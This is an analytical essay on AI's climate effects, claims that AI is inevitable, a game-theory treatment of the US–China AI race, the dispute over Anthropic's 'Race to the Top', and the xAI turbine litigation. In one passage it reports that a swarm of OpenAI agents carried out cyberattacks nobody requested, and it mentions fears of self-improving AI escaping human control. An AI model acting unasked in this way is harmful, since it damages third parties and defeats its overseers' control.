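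Burning the 50,000 barrels of oil a day that Exxon adds would emit nearly 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. It would be wrong to attribute all of that to Microsoft's software, just as it would be to credit Google's map with every solar panel. Extra oil lowers the price a little, so other producers pump less. If they cut back by half as much as Exxon adds, the world burns only 25,000 more barrels a day, and the enabled emissions are about 4 million tonnes a year.

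The Alpines worked with Nathan Geldner, an independent researcher, and Maksym Chepeliev, an economist at Purdue University, to estimate such effects worldwide. Their study came out in *npj Climate Action* in August 2026, a year after the journal published Stern's paper.

They first collected evidence of how much AI helps each industry. Advisers to the oil industry expect large gains. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could cut the cost of drilling new wells in the US by about 30% and increase the amount of recoverable oil there by 8 to 20%, according to IET's *AI could drive more fossil fuel emissions than it avoids*. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie thinks AI could unlock another 470 billion barrels from existing fields, Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution* reports. That is more than twelve years of world oil use. BCG, the source of the 5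 to 10% claim, says that AI cuts the time needed to process some underground surveys from a year to about two weeks.

The researchers turned this evidence into productivity shocks, meaning changes in how much each industry can produce from the same inputs. They then used a model of the world economy to calculate how prices, production and consumption would respond. Their scenarios ranged from no use of AI to heavy use, and they adjusted the results to fit the IEA's projections for 2035.

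AI's estimated net effect was to raise emissions by 0.47 to 1.8 Gt a year, or 1.2 to 4.8% of the energy sector's 2024 emissions, after subtracting the reductions from AI's use in renewable energy. In Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions*, Holly Alpine says that emissions fell in the 64 scenarios only when AI did not raise fossil fuel productivity. To keep emissions flat, AI would have to improve renewables four to five times as much as it improves oil and gas.

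These two findings are consistent only if renewables gained that much more in few or none of the scenarios. "Only when fossil gains were zero" therefore describes the chosen scenarios. It does not mean that emissions must rise whenever AI helps an oil company, and counting scenarios doesn't show how likely any of them is.

News reports also confused two ranges. Public Citizen's *New Peer-Reviewed Study Finds that AI Boosts Fossil Fuels More than Renewables* says that enabled emissions "in isolation" are 3.3 to 13.3 times as large as data centres' current emissions. Scotten (2026), in *The Hidden AI Carbon Emissions That Aren't Being Counted*, applies those multiples to the net rise. The net rise is only about 2.6 to 10 times the IEA's figure of 180 million tonnes for data centres. The higher multiples match enabled emissions of about 0.6 to 2.4 Gt, before subtracting any emissions avoided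 by helping renewables. Public Citizen's press release is more careful on this point, although the group campaigns against the technology companies.

### Objections to the oil study

The model leaves out breakthroughs in clean technology, such as fusion or batteries that store power for weeks. Huang and Schmidt are betting on these breakthroughs, so the study can't prove them wrong. Michael Lazarus, a climate researcher who advised the authors, told Axios that "there is a lot of AI dreaming out there" and that he didn't know how anyone would model it. That is a fair answer for a modeller. *At least for now, AI is making climate change worse* (Roberts 2026) therefore has the right qualification in its title.

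Roberts, who interviewed Holly Alpine and Chepeliev for his podcast, also asked whether the model undercounts AI's help for renewables. Alpine had given Scotten two reasons why renewables gain less from AI than fossil fuels do. Slow permits and fragmented regulation hold renewables back, and AI can't do much about either. Fossil fuels also supply far more of the world's energy, so the same percentage improvement adds more energy.

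The point about size is strong today, but it weakens every year as solar and wind grow. The point about permits is harder to judge, because AI could plausibly help officials process paperwork but is unlikely to persuade villagers to accept a power line. The modelled gains for both industries also rest partly on forecasts by banks, consultants and companies. Oil companies promoting their AI to investors may exaggerate as much as technology companies promoting their solar maps.

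Roberts also asked whether other suppliers would step in if Microsoft stopped serving oil companies. They might, and Microsoft would then do less good by quitting. The study's total would not change, because it covers AI from any supplier. The authors want governments to limit AI-driven gains in fossil fuel production directly, which partly meets the objection because the limits would bind every supplier under those governments.

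The American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's main lobby, responded to the study by saying its members are producing more energy "while reducing emissions". Better technology can reduce leaks and the fuel that drilling uses, but not the carbon dioxide from burning the oil, which accounts for most of a barrel's total. Brian Janous, who used to work with Holly Alpine at Microsoft and now develops data centres, expects clean technology to win anyway. He told Axios he was glad the Alpines were applying pressure, but wasn't sure what it would change.

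### Why the estimates disagree

| | IEA (2025) | Stern and colleagues | The Alpines, Geldner and Chepeliev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors | Industry, transport, buildings | Power, meat and dairy, light vehicles | Mainly energy production |
| Adoption of AI | Widespread | Ambitious or very ambitious | From none to heavy |
| Rebound | Mentioned, not subtracted | Left out | Included where lower prices raise demand |
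| Help for fossil fuels | Left out | Left out | Included |
| Effect in a year, before data centres' own emissions | Cut of 1.4 Gt | Cut of 3.2–5.4 Gt | Rise of 0.47–1.8 Gt |

The estimates have opposite signs but could both be right, because they mostly measure different things. The savings the IEA estimates come from energy users, while the Alpines and their co-authors mainly studied energy producers.

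Published estimates can be combined to give either a net cut or a net rise in emissions. Subtracting 0.35 Gt for data centres from the IEA's cut of 1.4 Gt in 2035 leaves 1.05 Gt. Subtracting the oil study's low estimate of 0.47 Gt leaves a net cut of about 0.6 Gt, while using its high estimate of 1.8 Gt gives a rise of about 0.75 Gt. If companies adopt only half of what the IEA assumed, emissions rise slightly even with the low estimate. The figures come from different models, so these totals are too rough to use as a forecast.

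Stern and colleagues' food savings could turn it back into a cut, if half the world's meat eaters cooperate.

### What would narrow the gap

Estimates of data centres' own emissions are the easiest part to improve. The IEA wants technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically, and the companies already meter it. Reporting electricity use for each kind of task would show how much goes to work with any climate benefit.

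The best evidence on avoided emissions would come from trials with a comparison group. A property company with 200 similar office buildings could turn on AI heating control in 100 of them, chosen at random, and compare the two groups' heating bills after a winter. Such trials would also capture some rebound, such as tenants turning up the heat because it has become cheaper, but not effects on the whole economy. Someone would also have to track how many buildings, factories and lorries use the tools, because the IEA's 1.4 Gt depends more on that number than on the savings in any one building.

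Enabled emissions are the hardest to measure, partly because nobody has to report them. Technology companies only have to count emissions from their own operations, as Holly Alpine complained to Scotten. But companies can evidently estimate the extra oil output, since Microsoft and ExxonMobil announced an expected gain in barrels per day when it was good publicity. If companies published an estimate for each large contract, and the actual output a few years later, these figures would replace much of the guesswork.

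Researchers could also run both sets of assumptions through one model. Chepeliev's model already includes prices and fossil fuels. Adding Stern's improvements in power, food and transport would show how much of Stern's estimated 3.2 to 5.4 Gt reduction remains once cheaper energy leads people to use more of it. Chepeliev would need Stern's data, which is available on reasonable request.

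## Claims that AI is inevitable and that rivals must be beaten

Estimates of AI's net emissions are useful only to people who can still decide how much AI to build, and if AI is inevitable, as some claim, no one can make that decision.

The claim that AI is inevitable is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society must adapt to it. History partly supports this view. Inventors often reach the same idea independently, as Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray did with the telephone, so stopping one inventor rarely stops an invention. But people have also left feasible technologies alone. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and thirty years later no one has credibly reported cloning a human. Airlines gave up supersonic flight in 2003. Both were easier to give up than AI would be, since neither offered much profit or military power.

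Taken strictly, the claim that AI is inevitable undermines the argument that it must be built, because nobody needs to urge people to build something that will arrive anyway. If AI is certain to come and certain to avert the catastrophe, granting or refusing a single planning permit won't change the outcome.

Speakers can avoid this problem in two ways. They can say that AI is coming but that sooner is better, which is Andreessen's argument about the harm done by delay. Or they can say that AI is coming but that who builds it, and how safely, is still undecided. Amodei (2026) takes the second approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The catastrophe is then AI in the wrong hands, which is to be averted by having the right people build it. This version is consistent,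 but it justifies helping only the careful AI companies rather than the whole industry, and any company can claim to be careful.

### What senators heard

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented and grouped passages from the hearings by theme. Industry witnesses repeatedly expressed three beliefs, which senators adopted: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies serve the country's values and interests by building it. Leach calls the third belief "AI nationalism".

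William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Blumenthal was predicting a political outcome that he, as a senator, could influence more than most people. Two witnesses at the same hearing, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a public letter asking for a six-month pause.

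Russell also told the senators that human-level AI would be worth at least 14 quadrillion dollars, "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". AI can look inevitable because a great many people want that money, and this explanation doesn't require technology to have a logic of its own. Russell signed the letter, so he presumably thought they could hold back for six months.

Leach noticed that senators tended to drop qualifications when they repeated witnesses' claims. Altman said that OpenAI's systems could not yet help with climate change or curing cancer. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

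The study is good evidence that these beliefs were present, but weaker evidence that they dominated. Leach was looking for industry influence and did not count how often each belief appeared or was disputed. The paper also gives differing counts of the witnesses. The method section and appendix both give 21, but the discussion describes industry representatives as "ten of sixteen", a clear majority. Ten of 21 would be just under half. The appendix lists only eight people purely as technology industry, and getting to ten seems to require adding Bengio and Gary Marcus, two academics with industry ties who are among the industry's better-known critics. Several others had worked in the industry, but Leach's description of the participants as "overwhelmingly" from it is too strong.

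Leach observes that industry representatives called AI inevitable and also too fragile to survive anything but light regulation, but the quotations mostly come from different people. Dally's remark about the genie implied that AI was inevitable. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation" that would not hinder innovation, and Altman hoped new laws would spare small companies and researchers. Different people in an industry can hold these two opinions without any of them contradicting themselves. Dally comes closest to contradicting himself, because he also urged the senators to preserve the American lead.

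### Unstoppable everywhere, fragile in one country

Dally's two statements are compatible if AI is unstoppable worldwide but easy to slow in one country. Suppose ten countries each have an independent 30% chance of building some advanced system within a decade. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97%. If one country bans the work, that chance falls only to 96%, but the country's chance of building the system itself falls from 30% to zero.

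If there are only two serious builders, each with an 80% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is again about 96%. But a ban in one builder's country lowers it to 80%, and bans in both countries lower it to zero. The real world is closer to this case. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* points out that American and Chinese companies lead the field by a wide margin.

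The builders also depend on each other. Tarun Chhabra, testifying for Anthropic in favor of tighter export controls, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could catch up (Chhabra 2025). In a paper on what 2028 might look like, Anthropic also asks policymakers to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. If Chinese developers depend heavily on American models, slower American progress would slow them too. Anyone who thinks export controls work also accepts that governments can slow AI development.

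Dally was right about software that is already public, because anyone can copy it. But training the most advanced models still takes huge numbers of chips, housed in buildings that satellites can see. That may change, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability. Limits based on counting chips will therefore get harder to enforce.

Leach quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote in 1980 that people have the most freedom of choice when they first introduce a technology, and lose it as equipment, investment and habit accumulate. Winner's example was a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. It eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. When an organisation representing farm workers sued over the use of tax money, many people dismissed the critics as enemies of progress, though the university could have spent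 the money on something else. Karpf (2026) applies the same idea to AI in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that nothing about its future is inevitable because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. On Winner's account, though, AI becomes harder to avoid each year that people act on the belief that it is inevitable.

### The race as a game

Even if two countries could stop AI together, each may have a good reason not to stop first. A simple game with invented numbers shows when this happens. Each country either races or accepts a limit on how fast it develops AI. Being ahead is worth 100 to a country, being level 60, and being behind 20. A catastrophe leaves both with 0.

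If both accept the limit, the chance of catastrophe is 5%, so each country's expected value is 60 × 0.95 = 57. In the "moderate danger" column below, the chance is 20% if one country races and 40% if both do. In the "high danger" column, the chances are 50% and 60%. Each cell gives country A's expected value first.

| A's choice | B's choice | Moderate danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Limit | 57, 57 | 57, 57 |
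| Race | Limit | 80, 16 | 50, 10 |
| Limit | Race | 16, 80 | 10, 50 |
| Race | Race | 36, 36 | 24, 24 |

When the danger is moderate, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing yields 80 instead of 57 if the other country accepts the limit, and 36 instead of 16 if the other races. So both race and get 36, although both would get 57 if they both accepted the limit. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone doesn't solve it, because each country gains by breaking its word.

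Verification can solve this problem even if inspectors miss many cheats. Suppose they catch a cheat with probability d, early enough for the other country to join the race on equal terms. Cheating is then worth 36d + 80(1 − d), which is less than 57 if d is above about 52%.

When the danger is high, neither country wants to race alone, since 50 is less than 57. But if the other country races, joining in is still better than holding back, by 24 to 10. The right choice therefore depends on what each country believes about the other. If A thinks B will race with probability p, A does better to accept the limit when

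57(1 − p) + 10p > 50(1 − p) + 24p

which is true when p is below one third. Two countries that each think the other is more likely than not to race will therefore both race, and each can then cite the other's behaviour as proof that it was right. Neither needs to have wanted the race. Fear of a German bomb that never came close helped to start the American atomic bomb project.

The race argument depends most on the value of 20 assigned to being behind. If second place were worth 50, a country whose rival was racing under moderate danger would get 40 by holding back and 36 by joining in, so it should hold back. Burgum's version of the argument therefore needs an estimate of how bad losing would be. If, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, everyone dies no matter who builds advanced AI, every outcome in which either country races is worth zero, and racing never does better than accepting the limit.

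The game also treats each country as a single player, but the United States has rival AI companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Coxon said both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. Rivalry with China can't easily justify a race between two companies in San Francisco, because American law could bind both. Amodei wants such companies to coordinate, but says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without the government's help.

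### What each side says about China

Many American policymakers and think tanks describe the competition as zero-sum, according to The Cairo Review. In this view, whoever first builds something like human-level AI wins, because they can use the advantage for strategic gain. Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 are similar. In one, democracies have a commanding lead, and in the other, the Chinese Communist Party is competitive near the frontier because American policymakers failed to tighten controls on chips or loosened them. Neither scenario is defined by an agreement between the United States and China.

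China's aims are less clear. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A 2025 plan called "AI Plus" set a target of more than 90% adoption of AI devices and agents across the economy by 2030. Neither target is a plan to build superintelligence first, though some Chinese companies do want to move in that direction. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said that its goal is human-level AI.

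Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, and the White House announced that China and the United States would set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi said the technology must develop under human control, while Donald Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it threatens humanity. Trump wants AI development to stay exactly as it is, according to n-tv's *China und USA richten Hotline für KI-Vorfälle ein* (2026).

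In public, then, the Chinese president sounds more open to a limit than the American one. Xi's remark is weak evidence about what China would do, since it doesn't commit the country to anything and "human control" could mean control by the Party. At one of the hearings Leach studied, Senator Chris Coons worried about AI that reinforces the Party's values. But Xi's remark doesn't fit well with the assumption that China will race no matter what, and in the high-danger game that assumption is enough to start the race.

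Export controls make it harder for China to race successfully, but they probably also make Chinese officials more certain that the United States is racing. Amodei wants both the controls and talks with China about safety. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly combines a longer American lead, which would provide time and leverage, with research into verification between parties that distrust each other. The combination could work if China thinks it can negotiate an end to the controls, but if it sees them as permanent, it has little to gain by accepting a limit.

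A commentary from the Toda Peace Institute argues that coordination among democracies is not enough, and proposes a United Nations process on verification that draws on decades of arms control. Amodei's plan includes coordination with authoritarian governments, but only as its third step and "to the extent this is possible". In the game, a limit that binds only one side's companies leaves the other side free to race.

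### Staying ahead in order to be careful

The safety-minded form of the argument is that careful developers must stay ahead because careless ones will otherwise decide how AI is developed. Anthropic is the best-known company to argue this, though Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, states the idea more cautiously than its critics do. He writes that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Since several companies can build AI, he argues, one that builds it carefully can lower the total risk by publishing its safety methods, attracting the best staff and pressing competitors to match it. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

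Amodei says explicitly that this approach doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. It works even for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully. But he still argues for being first when it comes to countries, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

He concedes that there is a "real tension" in the strategy, because a leading company prompts the others to be more careful but also speeds up the whole field. Whether the strategy helps depends on which effect is larger. Suppose that AI would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe without the careful company, that the company's example cuts this by a quarter, to 15%, and that each year of safety research before AI arrives removes a tenth of the remaining risk. If the company's success brings AI forward by two years, the lost research raises the risk to about 18.5%, which is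 still lower than it would have been without the company. If it brings AI forward by three years, the risk rises to about 20.6%, and the world would have been safer without the company.

Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record validates the strategy, and his main example is recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for practices that are easy to copy. There is also evidence of competitors weakening one another's standards. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military uses of their models but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

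The index is evidence against using nationality as a guide to safety. It gave failing grades to xAI, which is American, DeepSeek, which is Chinese, and Mistral, which is European. Mistral came last, although the European Union leads in safety regulation. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is partly about what they would do with AI that works, which a safety grade does not measure. But the index does not support the idea that an American winner would be careful.

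A lead helps safety only if the leading developer uses it to slow down. A developer that is a year ahead can stop for up to a year to test and repair its models without falling behind. In September Amodei decided it was time to slow down, partly because AI had begun to speed up AI development, and partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, although he still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

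Karpf says Altman and Musk both responded favourably. If they meant it, the American companies are in something like the high-danger game, where each would accept a limit if it trusted the others to do the same, and a law could give them that trust. Karpf welcomes the worry about a race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the proposal comes from the head of the company that is winning.

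### The statement against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signers say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

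*AISN #86*, the organisers' own newsletter, reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included Marcus, McKibben and Soares, who wants a global ban on advanced AI, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, said the signers agree on very little except that a company becomes dangerous once it believes everyone will be better off if it dominates. The breadth of the list shows how widely people distrust the careful-leader argument, but it also means that the signers have no common alternative.

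In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) lists three charges against Anthropic from the Center's announcement. The first is that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. The second is that in February it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that governs how it handles dangerous models, by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. The third is that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

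A player in a prisoner's dilemma can race and still sincerely prefer that everyone stop, so the first charge need not imply hypocrisy. The same reasoning applies to the second charge, because pausing alone yields 16 when racing yields 36. The second charge still counts against the Race to the Top, since the company that was supposed to raise others' standards gave up a commitment of its own. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" to show that it was "open for business".

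The third charge is the most serious if true, because anyone who sincerely wants a limit should be working to get one. Soares, writing as So8res, makes this point in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He is unsure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because you would do it more safely than your competitors, but he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that force the choice.

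The record on this test is mixed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged a draft bill that leaked from the company stronger than its main rival in some ways and weaker in others. He did not find it clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. In his second essay, published after the statement, Amodei asks for laws that would require outside evaluators inside AI companies and set speed limits to prevent full self-improvement. Anthropic had already begun admitting such evaluators voluntarily.

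That essay comes closest to a reply, because it defends the strategy the signers reject. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that the company had answered similar criticism from Coxon in September by saying it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry".

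The claim about safeguards and the signers' verdict can both be true, because a company can be safer than its competitors and still not be safe enough to build advanced AI. Anthropic ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's index with a C+, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, still signed the statement. If someone is bound to build advanced AI soon, the careful-leader argument only requires a company to be safer than its competitors. A C+ would be a poor reason to go ahead if governments could agree on a limit and verify it.

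## How the argument is used to obtain energy, permits and lighter regulation

People who say that AI must be built usually want something from a government, such as electricity, land, a permit or an exemption from a law. In 1998 the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of how such requests can succeed, which they called securitisation. In their theory, a speaker presents something as a threat to survival, and an audience that accepts this then tolerates measures it would normally refuse.

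Wertman and Kaunert (2023) list the theory's three components: the thing under threat (the "referent object"), the speaker who declares it threatened, and the audience the speaker has to persuade. Léonard and Kaunert explain that the speaker has only made a "securitizing move" until the audience agrees. Buzan and Wæver describe the measures as "urgent and exceptional" in a later definition, quoted by Stritzel (2007).

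Scholars still dispute parts of securitisation theory. *A Methodological Discussion on Evaluating the Success of Any Securitizing Move* (2024) objects that the theory depends on the audience but doesn't specify clearly enough who the audience is. Floyd discusses a dispute over whether securitisation requires emergency measures that break the ordinary rules.

Securitisation theory does not test whether a threat is real. True and false warnings have the same structure, so finding that structure in a document doesn't discredit the document. Securitisation is also broader than the necessity argument, because an official can call an energy shortage a threat to the nation without claiming that AI would avert anything. Each case below therefore needs two checks: whether the necessity argument appears in the document, and whether the people in charge would have decided differently without it.

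### Emergency powers for energy

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump signed *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (Federal Register, 2025). He called the country's insufficient energy production "an unusual and extraordinary threat" to its economy, national security and foreign policy. He told agencies to speed up energy projects by using emergency powers, including those under the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act.

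The order is a clear securitising move, but it doesn't mention AI. Trump came closest when he warned about the energy needed "to power the next generation of technology". He was describing new technology as a cause of the energy shortage rather than as a way to avert a catastrophe.

E&E News' *Trump ‘energy emergency’ centers on tech boom, national defense* takes the phrase to refer to the booming technology industry. It also reports that Trump pledged during the campaign to declare an emergency over energy costs, so he would probably have declared one without the AI boom. His definition of energy covers oil, gas, coal, uranium, geothermal heat and flowing water, but not wind or sunlight, a strange omission for a country short of electricity. In February 2025 the Senate voted 52 to 47 along party lines against ending the emergency, which may show loyalty to the president more than belief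 in the threat.

In one order that April, Trump told agencies to look for places where coal plants could power AI data centres. In another, he blamed such centres for part of a surge in electricity demand. In May the Energy Department ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, eight days before it was due to close. Such orders last at most 90 days, and the department has repeatedly renewed this one.

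The chair of Michigan's utility regulator said there was no emergency. Consumers Energy, which runs the plant, put the net cost of keeping it open at $80 million by the end of September 2025. Growing demand from AI may be a decent reason to keep old plants available for a few years, but that demand does not show that the Midwest would have run short of power that summer.

Utilities can often get gas plants for data centres approved without arguing that AI is needed to avert catastrophe. In August 2025 Louisiana's utility regulators approved three plants, with about 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, so that the utility Entergy could supply a Meta data centre. Entergy would hardly have built them without demand from AI, but the necessity argument had little to do with the approval. Supporters talked about jobs and investment, and Entergy mainly had to show that a very large customer wanted power.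 Meta's contract runs for 15 years and gas plants usually run for 30 or more, so critics asked who would pay for the plants after the contract ends.

### Permits for data centres

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. The plan compares AI with the space race and promises to keep rejecting "radical climate dogma" so that companies can build data centres and power plants quickly. It treats climate policy as an obstacle and doesn't promise that AI will solve climate change.

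On the same day, Trump signed *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), one of three AI-related orders according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watt's Next?* (2025). The order covers AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and the equipment they depend on. The equipment listed includes gas turbines and coal and nuclear equipment, but not wind turbines or solar panels.

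Qualifying projects can get loans, grants, tax incentives and sites on federal land. Trump also told the Environmental Protection Agency to help speed up permits by changing its rules under the clean air and water laws. If federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost, agencies are to presume that the aid doesn't trigger an environmental review. A billion-dollar data centre could therefore receive 490 million dollars in federal aid without the aid triggering a review.

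The order is closer to industrial policy than to securitisation. Trump's stated reason for it was to "vault the United States further into the lead" on technologies he called essential to security, prosperity and scientific leadership. Calling them essential is part of a necessity argument, but he named no catastrophe, and extending a lead is not an emergency. The measures are also mostly changes to ordinary rules.

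It also revoked an order that Joe Biden had signed six months earlier. Biden's order also offered federal land for AI data centres in the name of national security and American leadership, but it required developers to bring enough clean power to match what they used. Both presidents thought the country needed data centres quickly, but they disagreed about which fuel should power them.

### The turbines in Southaven

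Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, has data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, and powers them partly with gas turbines in nearby Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines would not need air permits, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). The regulator considered them mobile, because each sat on a trailer, and temporary, because each would stay for less than 12 months. The same reasoning would apply to turbines that powered something other than AI.

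The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which private citizens can enforce in court. It said the site had at least 27 turbines, with a capacity of 495 megawatts, which could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog. The NAACP asked the court to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation and to stop the turbines until xAI had permits.

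By June there were 57 turbines, according to court filings described in Mississippi Free Press' *Trump Administration Backs xAI in Southaven Air Pollution Lawsuit* (2026). In October the NAACP's lawyers estimated that the plant could emit more than 5,000 tons, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). The number of turbines had roughly doubled while the emissions estimate had tripled, so either the newer turbines are larger or dirtier, or the lawyers changed their assumptions. Both estimates are of potential emissions, and nobody has measured the actual emissions.

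On 15 June the federal government asked to join the case and dismiss it. *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) argues that the NAACP "threatens American national, economic, and energy security" by trying to shut off power for AI that supports military operations. In an attached statement, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that xAI's model, Grok, had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the war with Iran. He added that if the plant closed, xAI would lose capacity to train new versions and the military would find it harder to "keep pace with adversaries" (Terrill, 2026, *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*).

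This includes most of the necessity argument: a threat, AI as the protection against it, and a constraint that must be removed. It lacks a reason to think that nothing else would work. Stanley described Grok as "one of only four" leading proprietary models that can support national security work, and one of three suitable for the military's most secret networks, so there are substitutes by his own account. He also said that the government version of Grok has features no other leading model offers. Even if that is true, he would still have to show that the military can't manage without them.

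The need for this much electricity is even harder to defend. Stanley said that users of Maven, the system through which the military uses Grok, process nearly two billion tokens (words or parts of words) a day on the top-secret network. If each answer takes 500 tokens and one watt-hour, that requires about 4 megawatt-hours a day. The original 27 turbines could produce almost 12,000. Even if the estimate is a hundred times too low, about 3% of their output would be enough. The rest of the plant's power goes to training new models and serving xAI's other customers. The military does want better versions of Grok, which require training, but that need is much less urgent than an operation already under way.

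The NAACP was not asking the court to close the plant permanently. In July 2025 a Tennessee health department had given xAI a permit for 15 turbines, about six months after the company applied. The security argument therefore had to justify running the Southaven turbines without permits, which is harder than justifying a power plant.

By autumn the claims were stronger. In a 12 October brief, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026), xAI told an appeals court that "the American military relies on Grok for targeting operations". On 19 October the trial judge, Debra Brown, ruled that the government could join the case but not dismiss it.

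Four days later the government filed a new complaint, which Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) quotes. The government's lawyers repeated their June sentence about the threat to security with two changes. They replaced "Artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which is now the administration's name for all AI. They also wrote that the innovation is "essential to" military operations, whereas in June they had written that it "supports" them. They cited the same statement by Stanley for this stronger claim.

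On 30 October Brown also denied xAI's request to dismiss the case. She held that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules, and that the regulator's opinion did not bind the court. She has not decided whether xAI broke the law (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026).

The government gave national security as its reason for trying to end the lawsuit, but it had not really asked the judge to accept that argument. Its lawyers wrote in June that their reasons "do not dictate whether this Court should dismiss this case", because they believed the executive branch could end such a lawsuit for any reason. Laura Thoms of Earthjustice went further and said, "This isn't about national security." That is too strong, since the military does use Grok.

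### Overriding state laws

Early in 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan, and companies asked for help against China. OpenAI asked for federal law to override state AI rules. It also wrote that if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted work and American ones could not, the race was "effectively over". Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, and for the government to test models for security risks. Running all year, that much capacity would supply 438 terawatt-hours, nearly as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025.

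The plan did favour fast permits and discourage federal agencies from funding AI projects in states with burdensome AI rules. But the government largely agreed with the companies before they wrote in to ask for help. Trump had already made American "global AI dominance" official policy in January.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a large tax and spending bill. Supporters said that a patchwork of state rules would help China win the AI race. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

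One of the disputed laws, due to take effect in Colorado on 30 June 2026, would require the developers and users of some AI systems to guard against discrimination. xAI sued on 9 April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, and the U.S. Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side. In the department's announcement, Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate said that "America's success in the AI race will depend on removing barriers to innovation".

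The government's complaint instead accused Colorado of violating the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause by compelling discrimination based on race, sex and religion, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). A judge can't strike down a state law merely because it slows AI, so the government's lawyers needed a constitutional argument, as they did in Mississippi.

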